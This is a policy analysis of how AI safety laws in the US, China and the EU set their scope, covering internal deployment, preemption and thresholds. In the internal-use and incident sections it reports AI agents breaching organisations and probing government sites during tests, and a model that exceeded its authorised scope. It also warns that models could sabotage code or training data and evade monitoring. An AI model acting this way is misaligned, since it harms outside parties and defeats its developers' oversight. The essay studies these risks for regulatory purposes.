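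Under China's earlier rules on synthetic media, companies offering services that can influence public opinion must file their algorithms, and so must the companies that provide the technology (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The measures on AI companions place their main duties on "providers" without distinguishing between the two kinds of company. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for leaving unclear who is regulated, and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

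California's law applies to the operator that makes the companion available to users, which is normally the app maker. That is reasonable for a suicide protocol, since the operator controls the conversation, but less so for a fault in the model itself, which every operator using the model would have to discover and work around separately. Lawmakers could require the model's developer to give its test results to app makers, and app makers to report serious incidents to the developer.

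### Business tools and changes of channel

A rule about public services also leaves out people who have little choice about using a system. An employer with 200,000 staff may require them to use an internal assistant, giving it more regular users than many public apps. Latham & Watkins thinks services for internal use probably fall outside China's companion measures because a company isn't offering them to the public. Other laws may cover decisions such as hiring and lending, but they won't necessarily require anyone to test how the assistant treats an employee who confides in it.

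Whether rules cover a model can also change when only its distribution channel does. Suppose a Chinese company closes a companion app with 300,000 monthly users and sells the same model to employers as a work assistant, with the same warm personality. The companion measures exclude work assistants only if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so a regulator could argue that the measures still apply. But the regulator would first have to learn how employees were using the product, and then explain why a tool for staff counts as a service to the public. If the company published the weights instead, the users would be even harder to trace.

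The DSA handles a fall in user numbers better than a move to a new product. The Commission can withdraw a designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a full year, so a brief dip doesn't end the duties. But each designation applies to a particular service. If a company moved its users to a new product built on the same model, the Commission would probably have to count that product's users and designate it separately.

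One remedy is to require a new assessment whenever a model moves to a channel with a different audience, and to make the developer pass on what it learned in the old channel. China's companion measures do part of this by requiring an assessment when an existing service adds a companion feature. They don't require one when a developer turns a companion model into something else.

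## Use inside the developer before release

Companies usually use a new model for their own coding and research before releasing it to customers. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found in early 2026 that the best models inside the leading companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A duty that begins at release does not cover the period of internal use before it, and never covers a model that the company uses only internally.

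### Why internal use carries risk

Models often have fewer safeguards inside the company than outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and are used by companies for research. Staff may also let an internal model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs on the company's servers, none of which a customer's chatbot can do there.

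Some of this work shapes later models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a model with bad goals, or one that someone had tampered with, could put security holes in the code it writes or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Tests of the successor just before its release might not find the damage. A thief can also steal an internal model's weights, or an employee can misuse it, even if the model is never released.

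Outsiders are also less likely to notice problems in an internal model, because the users, researchers and journalists who find faults in public models don't see it at work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that far less is known about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one.

### When duties could start

A lawmaker has four main starting events to choose from.

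| Starting event | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Covers models that the company never releases | Nobody knows yet what the model can do |
| First internal use | Covers models working on the company's code and research | Use can grow gradually, with no clear first day |
| First outside test | Gives regulators results from someone other than the developer | A developer can avoid the duty by inviting no one |
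| Public release | Has a date that everyone can see | Comes after months of internal use |

Suppose a company starts training a model on 1 January, lets staff use an early version from 1 April, invites outside testers on 1 August and releases the model on 1 October. A rule that takes effect at release would leave six months of internal use uncovered, and one that takes effect when outside testing begins would leave four. The voluntary 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 would cover little of that time.

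### California's confidential summaries

Under California's SB 53, the company in the example becomes a frontier developer on 1 January but does not have to publish a transparency report until 1 October. If its revenue is also above the law's threshold, it has further duties during the months in between.

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so the company has to decide where the line falls between ten researchers trying out a model, which probably wouldn't count, and a thousand relying on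 it every day, which probably would.

The developer must also send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a developer that made none would have nothing to summarise. But the law also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that promised an assessment in its framework and didn't make one would be in breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*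 (2026).

Late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosures and required developers to send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

This makes it hard to judge how the duty has worked. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so a developer on the default schedule should have filed several summaries by the end of the year. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for filing them but doesn't give the number received. The public can't tell which companies have filed, how much detail they gave or whether any summary led officials to act. Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive the summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent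 way to check them.

### New York, Illinois and a federal bill

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require quarterly summaries from large developers, but neither law takes effect until 2027. New York's law could cover an unreleased model trained in California if staff in a Manhattan office used it, since that may count as operating the model in New York. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's law lacks the whistleblower protections in SB 53. That is a significant gap for internal use, because employees may be the only people who see a problem. From 2028, Illinois's auditors could compare what a developer does internally with what it promises in its framework.

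The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill, would create a compulsory testing programme for developers of very large models, whether or not they release them. But its ban on deploying a model without taking part in the programme applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody. A company that used a model only internally could therefore ignore the programme for years, and officials might never learn that the model existed.

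### The EU's "placing on the market"

The EU's AI Act is unclear about whether it covers internal use, and Pistillo treats the question as open. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model "on the market", a phrase that in ordinary language excludes a model no outsider can access.

The Act's explanatory recitals support the opposite reading. They treat a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act defines putting into service to include supplying a system for the developer's "own use in the Union". A model needs tools, permissions and links to other software to do much work inside a company, so in practice it is nearly always part of a system. On this reading, a developer that gives its Paris engineers an unreleased coding agent has placed the underlying model on the market.

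The developer would have some counterarguments. The same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A regulator could reply that a coding agent is essential if it writes the software the company sells. The Act also exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. It would probably cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the fault, but not one that speeds up work on the company's next product. Research and testing before a system enters service are exempt too, so whether the Act applies depends largely on when testing ends and use begins.

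The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, handles the period before release better. Signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development. They must also describe how they have used the model, for example to develop or test other models. But they have to submit the detailed report containing this information only when they place the model on the market. Kwon and Casper expect that if a model stays inside the company, regulators will receive mainly the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The deadline for those incident reports ranges from 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

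### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 happened while companies were testing or training their own models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, during an evaluation of hacking skills, METR reported in August. The agents were working for OpenAI's evaluators, not for customers, so duties that begin at release didn't cover their actions, even if OpenAI had already released the model they ran on.

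On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By then Anthropic had released one of the models, Opus 4.7, and given customers access to another, Mythos 5, while the third was still internal.

In September, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an unreleased model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

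Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force. If both companies are large frontier developers, their frameworks had to cover internal use and they had to send Cal OES periodic summaries, even for unreleased models. It is much less clear that they had to report the incidents. Under SB 53, a break-in that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic harm is a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but a test of hacking skills may not be such a test. The EU's Code is broader, because its incident reports cover serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life. A signatory might have had to report to the EU if the Act covered the model.

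These incidents are good evidence that duties should start before release. They also show that starting early isn't enough if the law defines reportable incidents too narrowly. Quarterly summaries are a poor substitute for incident reports, since a summary sent at the end of September would reach officials about 11 weeks after a break-in in mid-July. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious.

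But the July break-ins happened during tests, which safety laws are supposed to encourage. If every test needed official permission, companies might run fewer of them. The incidents are therefore a stronger argument for requiring companies to contain tests properly and report failures quickly than for requiring a licence for internal use.

### Trade secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep their internal use of models private. If a company reports that it has moved much of its computing power to an internal model, rivals may infer that a new model is coming and speed up their own work. A detailed account of the company's monitoring could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade it.

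Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a short summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. They prioritise four questions: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. A company could answer all four in a few pages without revealing how it trains its models.

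Confidential reports are hard for outsiders to check, as California's experience shows. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks, but they think it has little incentive to do so because it would leave a written record that others could later use against it. Outside testers can provide a stronger check. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. Companies can therefore open internal models to outsiders without publishing their secrets, but these companies volunteered, and others could refuse unless a law required access.

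### Unfinished models

A model in development may change every day, so a report on it can be out of date before anyone reads it. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or after any significant change in internal use, whichever comes first. They also favour basing a report's length on how much the risk has grown since the last one. If little has changed, the developer could mostly confirm its earlier assessment.

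The developer would still have to decide which changes are significant, and Kwon and Casper warn that many small changes can add up even if none seems significant alone. Suppose a company must report any update that raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least 20%. Ten updates that each raise the score by 5% would raise it by 63% in total, but none would require a report. If the rule instead compared each update with the last reported version, the fourth would require a report, because the score would by then be about 22% higher.

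### Slower research

Paperwork for every experiment would slow research, including research on safety. Charnock and colleagues haven't estimated the cost of their proposal, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the process, since developers already produce much of the material for other documents.

A lawmaker could limit the burden by tying duties to how much access a model has. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. For example, a model that only answers questions in an isolated test environment might need only a log entry. One that edits the company's code under human review could go into a quarterly summary. One that can start training runs or change its own monitoring without review would need a full safety evaluation first. Most experiments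 would then need little paperwork.

Regulators can't easily see what access a model has, so they would depend on the developer's records. Kwon and Casper's alternative is a limit on the total computing power used to run the model, which is easier to verify but may not reflect risk. Access does at least provide a start date. Internal use can spread through a company without a clear beginning, but someone has to give the model permission to change code or start a training run, and the company can record when that happens.

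## Domestic deployment outside narrow rules

The main criticism of narrow rules concerns AI used within the country. If a law requires tests and reports only for frontier models, models that need a government licence or models sent abroad, it does not cover most of the AI that people use every day.

This describes the narrow laws accurately, and law firms have told clients much the same to reassure them. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a federal draft published that June would place no requirements on most companies that merely use AI. Mondaq adds that the draft wouldn't directly affect companies that build smaller models either, though AI suppliers might pass some duties on through their contracts. But another law may cover a use that one leaves out, so the charge needs separate tests for small models, for domestic users of export-controlled models, and for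 harmful uses of models whose developers have complied.

### Three different gaps

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in a December 2023 complaint that the system produced thousands of false matches, that staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of one, and that the company hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it. No frontier AI law would have required that test, because these laws cover "foundation models" and a single-purpose face matcher isn't one.

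An export rule has a different gap because it does not cover domestic users of the model it restricts. The jailbreak that reportedly prompted the June 2026 letter on Fable 5 would have worked just as well for a user in Ohio, who needed no licence.

The remaining gap concerns models whose developers have met every duty. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. California's SB 53 had just taken effect. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), xAI complies with that law by publishing a bare-bones framework. Even a thorough framework would not have had to mention these images, because the law requires frameworks to cover only catastrophic risk. California's attorney general opened an investigation that January under other laws.

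These gaps need different remedies. A lower compute threshold would cover more general-purpose models but still miss the face matcher. Requiring tests before domestic release would address the case of the user in Ohio, but it wouldn't have prevented Grok's images unless the testers had looked for that kind of misuse and the developer had acted on what they found.

### Existing law as a backstop

Defenders of narrow scope reply that other law already governs how people use AI. The FTC acted against Rite Aid without an AI statute, relying mainly on a general ban on unfair business practices, and the settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Employment law forbids discrimination whether a manager or a model rejects the applicant. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could sue the maker of screening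 software as an agent of the employers who used it. In 2025 another federal judge let a mother pursue product liability claims against the maker of the companion app Character.AI over her son's suicide.

These laws have some advantages over a frontier rule. They apply to models of any size and don't need updating when training methods change. They also address harm where it happens. A developer can't fully test in advance whether a screening tool will reject too many older applicants, because that depends partly on the employer's settings and on who applies. The risk of paying damages gives companies a reason to run tests that no regulator has ordered. Lawmakers never meant frontier laws to replace these laws, so it is unfair to fault SB 53 for ignoring biased hiring.

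The reply is weaker on timing. Most of these laws don't require anyone to evaluate a system before using it.

| Law | Required before use | What happens after harm |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | No general test | Orders against unfair or deceptive practices |
| US employment discrimination law | No general test, though an employer may later have to justify its selection method | Complaints and lawsuits |
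| Product liability | No general test | Damages |
| US medical device law | Official review of many devices that use AI | Reports of deaths and serious injuries, recalls |
| New York City's law on hiring software | A bias audit within the previous year | Fines |
| EU data protection law | A written assessment, if the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk | Fines and compensation |

Evaluation before use is therefore required mostly in particular sectors. Even there it can fail, as widespread "null compliance" with New York City's law shows.

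Enforcement that waits for harm can also come late. The FTC filed its complaint eleven years after Rite Aid began using facial recognition and three years after it stopped. Somebody also has to notice the harm, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model read her application. Enforcement also depends on who is in office. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group. Biased software often discriminates in this way.

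Laws that apply only after harm occurs help least with rare disasters. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and criminal law would punish the person who released the pathogen without requiring anyone to check beforehand whether a model could help make it. Existing law is a reasonable fallback for harms that victims can see and courts can value in money, but the objection to narrow scope mostly holds for hidden or irreversible harms.

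### How preemption can create a real gap

States can still regulate the models that a narrow federal law omits, unless it preempts state rules for those models. If Congress covers only a few developers and also bars states from covering the rest, the omitted models stay unregulated until Congress acts again.

Attempts to preempt state AI laws have a poor record in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium from a budget package. According to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from more than 130 groups, Congress later removed similar language from the annual defence bill.

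The next attempt included federal safety duties in return. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), they would have to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors. The auditors would check twice a year whether the company was complying and whether its safeguards were adequate, which goes further than Illinois's audits.

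In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. They could still enforce laws of general application and laws about what happens after deployment, including how companies offer and use AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal overseer, would supervise the auditors. Under the draft, its powers and the bar on state enforcement would both expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them.

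Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, it must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeds $50 million. The start-up would therefore have no such duties under federal law, and California could no longer impose them.

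The draft would preempt some state rules without a federal replacement. According to a document from Trahan's office, these include California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarking AI content. The document describes the state frontier laws as "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call notes that the draft itself makes no such distinction.

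### What counts as development

The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, and Bullock quotes the definition in full. The definition covers training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model meets safety thresholds for release, and it expressly includes evaluation before deployment.

Under the draft, a state could still punish a company for what its model did to people, but the draft would preempt a law that specifically required developers to test models before release. States could probably still make an employer audit hiring software before using it, since the definition covers only the developer's acts. This would leave states mainly with laws that apply after harm occurs and duties on the businesses that deploy AI, and those businesses usually know less about the model than its developer does.

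Lawyers disagree about how much further the bar would reach. DLA Piper expects state laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Bullock is less sure, because no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and he expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice, not how its drafters describe it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that a company could satisfy only by retraining its model might count as regulating development.

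Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. He is unsure whether it would displace Idaho's child safety law for chatbots. DLA Piper's view is easier to defend for a duty such as reminding users that they are talking to an AI, which an app maker can meet without changing the model. Bullock's worry is more serious for a law that forbids certain answers, because filtering the output may not be enough to comply.

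### The sponsors and their critics

In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government op-ed, Obernolte and Trahan call many of the state efforts serious work but argue that AI's risks cross state lines. Representative Erin Houchin, who joined them in releasing the draft, warned that fifty different state laws could cause the country to fall behind China, according to Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as making the leading state rules national standards.

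The complaint about fifty different laws is weak for existing frontier laws, which share the same cut-offs, but stronger for future laws, which might not match. Bullock makes a better case for federal action. He argues that the Commerce Department can write detailed rules and supervise auditors in a way that a state agency can't. Under the draft, the department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with a nearly empty one. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thinks enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good, mostly because of the state laws it would prevent from 2027 to 2029.

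Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the draft a "disastrous proposal" (Gizmodo, *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). The group argues that a divided Congress won't be able to adapt the federal framework that would replace state protections (Clubic, *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États*). It also says the draft ignores algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud, deepfakes and AI's effects on young people's mental health.

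The second half of that objection is weaker than it seems, because the draft leaves states most of their power over those subjects. A state could still ban discriminatory hiring or punish someone who spreads a deepfake, but it could no longer make developers address such problems in training, some of which can be fixed well only at that stage. The point about Congress is stronger. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The draft fails that test, because the $40 million start-up would lose its duties without gaining new ones.

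### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 the sponsors introduced the frontier part of their plan as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said it covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

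The bill drops the $50 million minimum for basic duties. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties depend on total revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
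| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

The start-up from the discussion of company size, with $60 million in revenue and $1.4 billion in research spending, would be a large developer here, though the state laws would put it in their lower tier. The phone maker with $30 billion in revenue would not be one, because it spends $300 million a year on AI, or $900 million over 36 months. It would therefore avoid the framework and audit that Illinois would otherwise require.

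The bill also narrows preemption. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states couldn't impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. They would keep general laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, which suggests that existing laws wouldn't survive despite the word "new". This is close to the exchange Bullock had said he could support, in which federal rules on a subject displace only state rules on the same subject.

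A gap remains for models below the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets a new Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. Suppose that in 2028 a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and it turns out to be very good at designing pathogens. The official couldn't bring it under the Act. A state that tried to require audits of such models would have to argue that they weren't "frontier AI" and so fell outside the ban on state rules, and if it lost, only Congress could act.

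The bill would affect export rules more. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of who used the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge it in court. Other federal officials couldn't restrict a frontier model on those grounds by any other means. That would probably rule out another export letter justified by imminent catastrophic risk, though officials might cite a different reason.

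As of 9 September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The broader June text was only a discussion draft, so neither text had displaced any state law.

### The December 2025 order on state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 places no safety duties on developers, and a president can't cancel state laws on his own. The order instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws it considers onerous. It also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state rules.

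Of the three measures, only the order has taken effect. Clubic reports that the task force joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI law, and that 36 state attorneys general have signed a statement opposing broad federal preemption. The order therefore creates a gap only where a court strikes down a state law or a state backs down, because no federal safety rule replaces the state law. A state may weaken its law to avoid a lawsuit, in which case no judge decides whether the federal objection was sound.

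### Colorado's retreat

Colorado tried the broad approach in 2024, when it passed what AI Central's *Free to Build* calls the first comprehensive state AI law. The law covered systems based on the decisions they influenced, such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance or health care, regardless of training compute. Developers and deployers had to guard against discrimination, and deployers also needed risk management programmes and impact assessments, with some relief for small businesses.

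The law would have covered a simple model that sorted job applications, so it would have closed much of the gap for small models. It probably wouldn't have covered Rite Aid's face matcher, because searching a suspected shoplifter wasn't one of the decisions it listed.

The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it, businesses objected to the cost, and legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026. xAI then sued, with the Justice Department's support. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 189, which repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one.

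From 1 January 2027, SB 189 requires disclosure and gives people a right to human review of consequential decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce it. None of the duties in AI Central's summary requires a company to assess a system before using it, so Colorado has largely moved from prevention to remedies for individuals. The June draft might have preempted even this law. The draft would have left laws about deployment alone, and AI Central describes SB 189 as one, but Bullock lists it among the laws the draft would almost certainly preempt.

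The repeal is better evidence about the politics of broad duties than about whether they work, since no company ever had to comply with the repealed ones. Suppose a broad law requires 8,000 companies to each get a $10,000 assessment every year, while a frontier law costs ten developers $2 million each. The broad law costs $80 million in total and gives 8,000 companies a reason to lobby against it, compared with $20 million and ten companies for the frontier law. The broad law might still prevent more harm per dollar, but it needs much more political support to last long enough for anyone to measure that.

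### The EU's high-risk uses

The EU also regulates AI by use, in a part of the AI Act separate from its rules on systemic-risk models. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. No compute threshold applies. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must test it, document how it works, manage its risks and make human oversight possible. Afterwards the provider must report serious incidents.

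The high-risk list includes most systems that identify people at a distance by their faces, so it would cover a European retailer that used facial recognition as Rite Aid did. It leaves out ordinary chatbots, however many people use them. A provider can also decide that a listed system isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as the system doesn't profile people. The provider must record its reasons and register the system, but the decision is mostly its own.

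For most listed uses, the provider also does the required assessment without an outside examiner. This keeps costs down for a small company selling a CV screener, but it means regulators will often learn of a bad assessment only after a complaint.

These duties haven't started. The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review. The delay was partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery from 2 December 2026. The ban addresses the misuse of Grok directly and applies regardless of the model's size or whether its developer has filed its reports.

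The delay's effects may last longer than 16 months. As passed in 2024, the AI Act exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, until their makers changed the design significantly. If that exemption moves with the new dates, an employer could buy an untested CV screener in November 2027 and keep using it for years.

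## Combining triggers, with six worked cases

The EU's AI Act identifies the largest models by training compute and CV-screening systems by their purpose, since either trigger alone would miss the other group. Most AI safety laws combine triggers, and joining words such as "and" or "or" can change a law's scope as much as the numerical thresholds do.

### "And", "or" and brackets

A rule that requires models to meet two tests covers no more models than the stricter test would alone, and a rule that requires only one of the two covers no fewer than the looser test would. Suppose developers have released 100 models, 8 of them dangerous. Twenty models meet a compute test, 15 meet a revenue test, and 10 meet both.

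| Rule | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test alone | 20 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Revenue test alone | 15 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Compute *and* revenue | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Compute *or* revenue | 25 | 6 | 2 | 19 |

Adding the revenue test with "and" removes eight harmless models from coverage, but also two dangerous ones. The share of covered models that are dangerous rises only from 25% to 30%, because revenue is only weakly related to danger in this example. Adding the test with "or" covers one more dangerous model and four more harmless ones.

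Joining triggers with "and" works well when a duty makes sense only if both conditions are true. For example, a law that requires an expensive audit might reasonably apply only to capable models whose developers can pay for it. "Or" suits facts that are alternative signs of the same thing, such as high revenue and heavy research spending, which both suggest that a developer can pay. It also suits separate dangers, since a model that can design pathogens needs testing even if it is bad at hacking.

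The framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed covers a company that develops models with more than 10^25 operations *and* either earns over $500 million a year from AI *or* spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the spending test were enough on its own, the rule would also cover a carmaker that spent over $1 billion a year developing small models for self-driving cars and never trained a large one.

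The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July 2026, requires a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test to fall into its heavier tiers. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI and sold nothing would therefore stay in the bottom tier, but Anthropic's proposal would cover it once it trained a large enough model.

A law that applies only when several conditions are all met can exclude the event that prompted it. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only if the computing used to train a system cost more than $100 million and the company offering it to others took in $500 million or more from it in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after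 OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, and that breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test. The revenue condition also seems to exempt a newly launched system, which has no revenue from the previous year.

### Tiers, filters and designation

Tiers make mistakes about scope less serious, because a company that the law covers needlessly may only have to file a short report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiers for outside audits of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the best. All of them would get at least the lightest of four levels of audit, which matches the best current practice. Companies closest to the state of the art would soon move to the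 next level, where auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word.

There aren't enough auditors to give every company a deep audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. If there were 300 of them and a deep audit took ten people six months, they could complete 60 a year. A law that demanded 200 would force companies to wait or encourage auditors to rush. They also warn that a badly set threshold can lead auditors to churn out poor work, and that small start-ups might give up on a product if they couldn't manage even a light audit.

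An appendix to the paper discusses weaknesses in the paper's one-year definition. If progress stalls, last year's best model will be nearly as good as this year's, so only models very near the top will qualify. The definition also misses specialised models that do badly on general tests but are dangerous in one field. To cover such models, the appendix suggests several thresholds, one for general ability and the others for particular risks. Meeting any one of them would be enough to require an audit.

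An easy-to-apply filter followed by a test works like an "and" rule, because a model must exceed the filter's threshold before anyone tests it. A regulator's power to designate individual models adds an "or", so the rule can also cover dangerous models below the threshold.

Existing rules and proposals differ on whether officials can add models to coverage, remove them or do both. The European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold, and can exempt one above it by accepting the developer's argument that the model shouldn't be covered. The FRONTIER Act would let an official remove developers from coverage by raising its thresholds, but not add any by lowering them. Under Executive Order 14409, a model is covered only if the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it.

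To use a power to add models, a regulator needs to know which ones are dangerous. Developers outside the rule don't send in reports, so officials have to learn this from researchers, whistleblowers or victims. A power to release models is less useful if decisions are slow, since a start-up that waits six months for an exemption might as well have done the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant exemptions rapidly, though they accept that this has its own difficulties. Either power could also be used to favour particular companies, so the law should require regulators to publish their reasons and should allow appeals.

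Lawmakers can reasonably set a wider scope if the harshest consequence has a separate trigger. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that would require large developers to test their models, but would never let the government block a model because of its developer's size alone. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

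### Six hypothetical cases

The following cases are invented.

1. A large firm earns $8 billion a year from AI and sells a closed model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, to the public worldwide.
2. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in yearly AI research spending sells a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.
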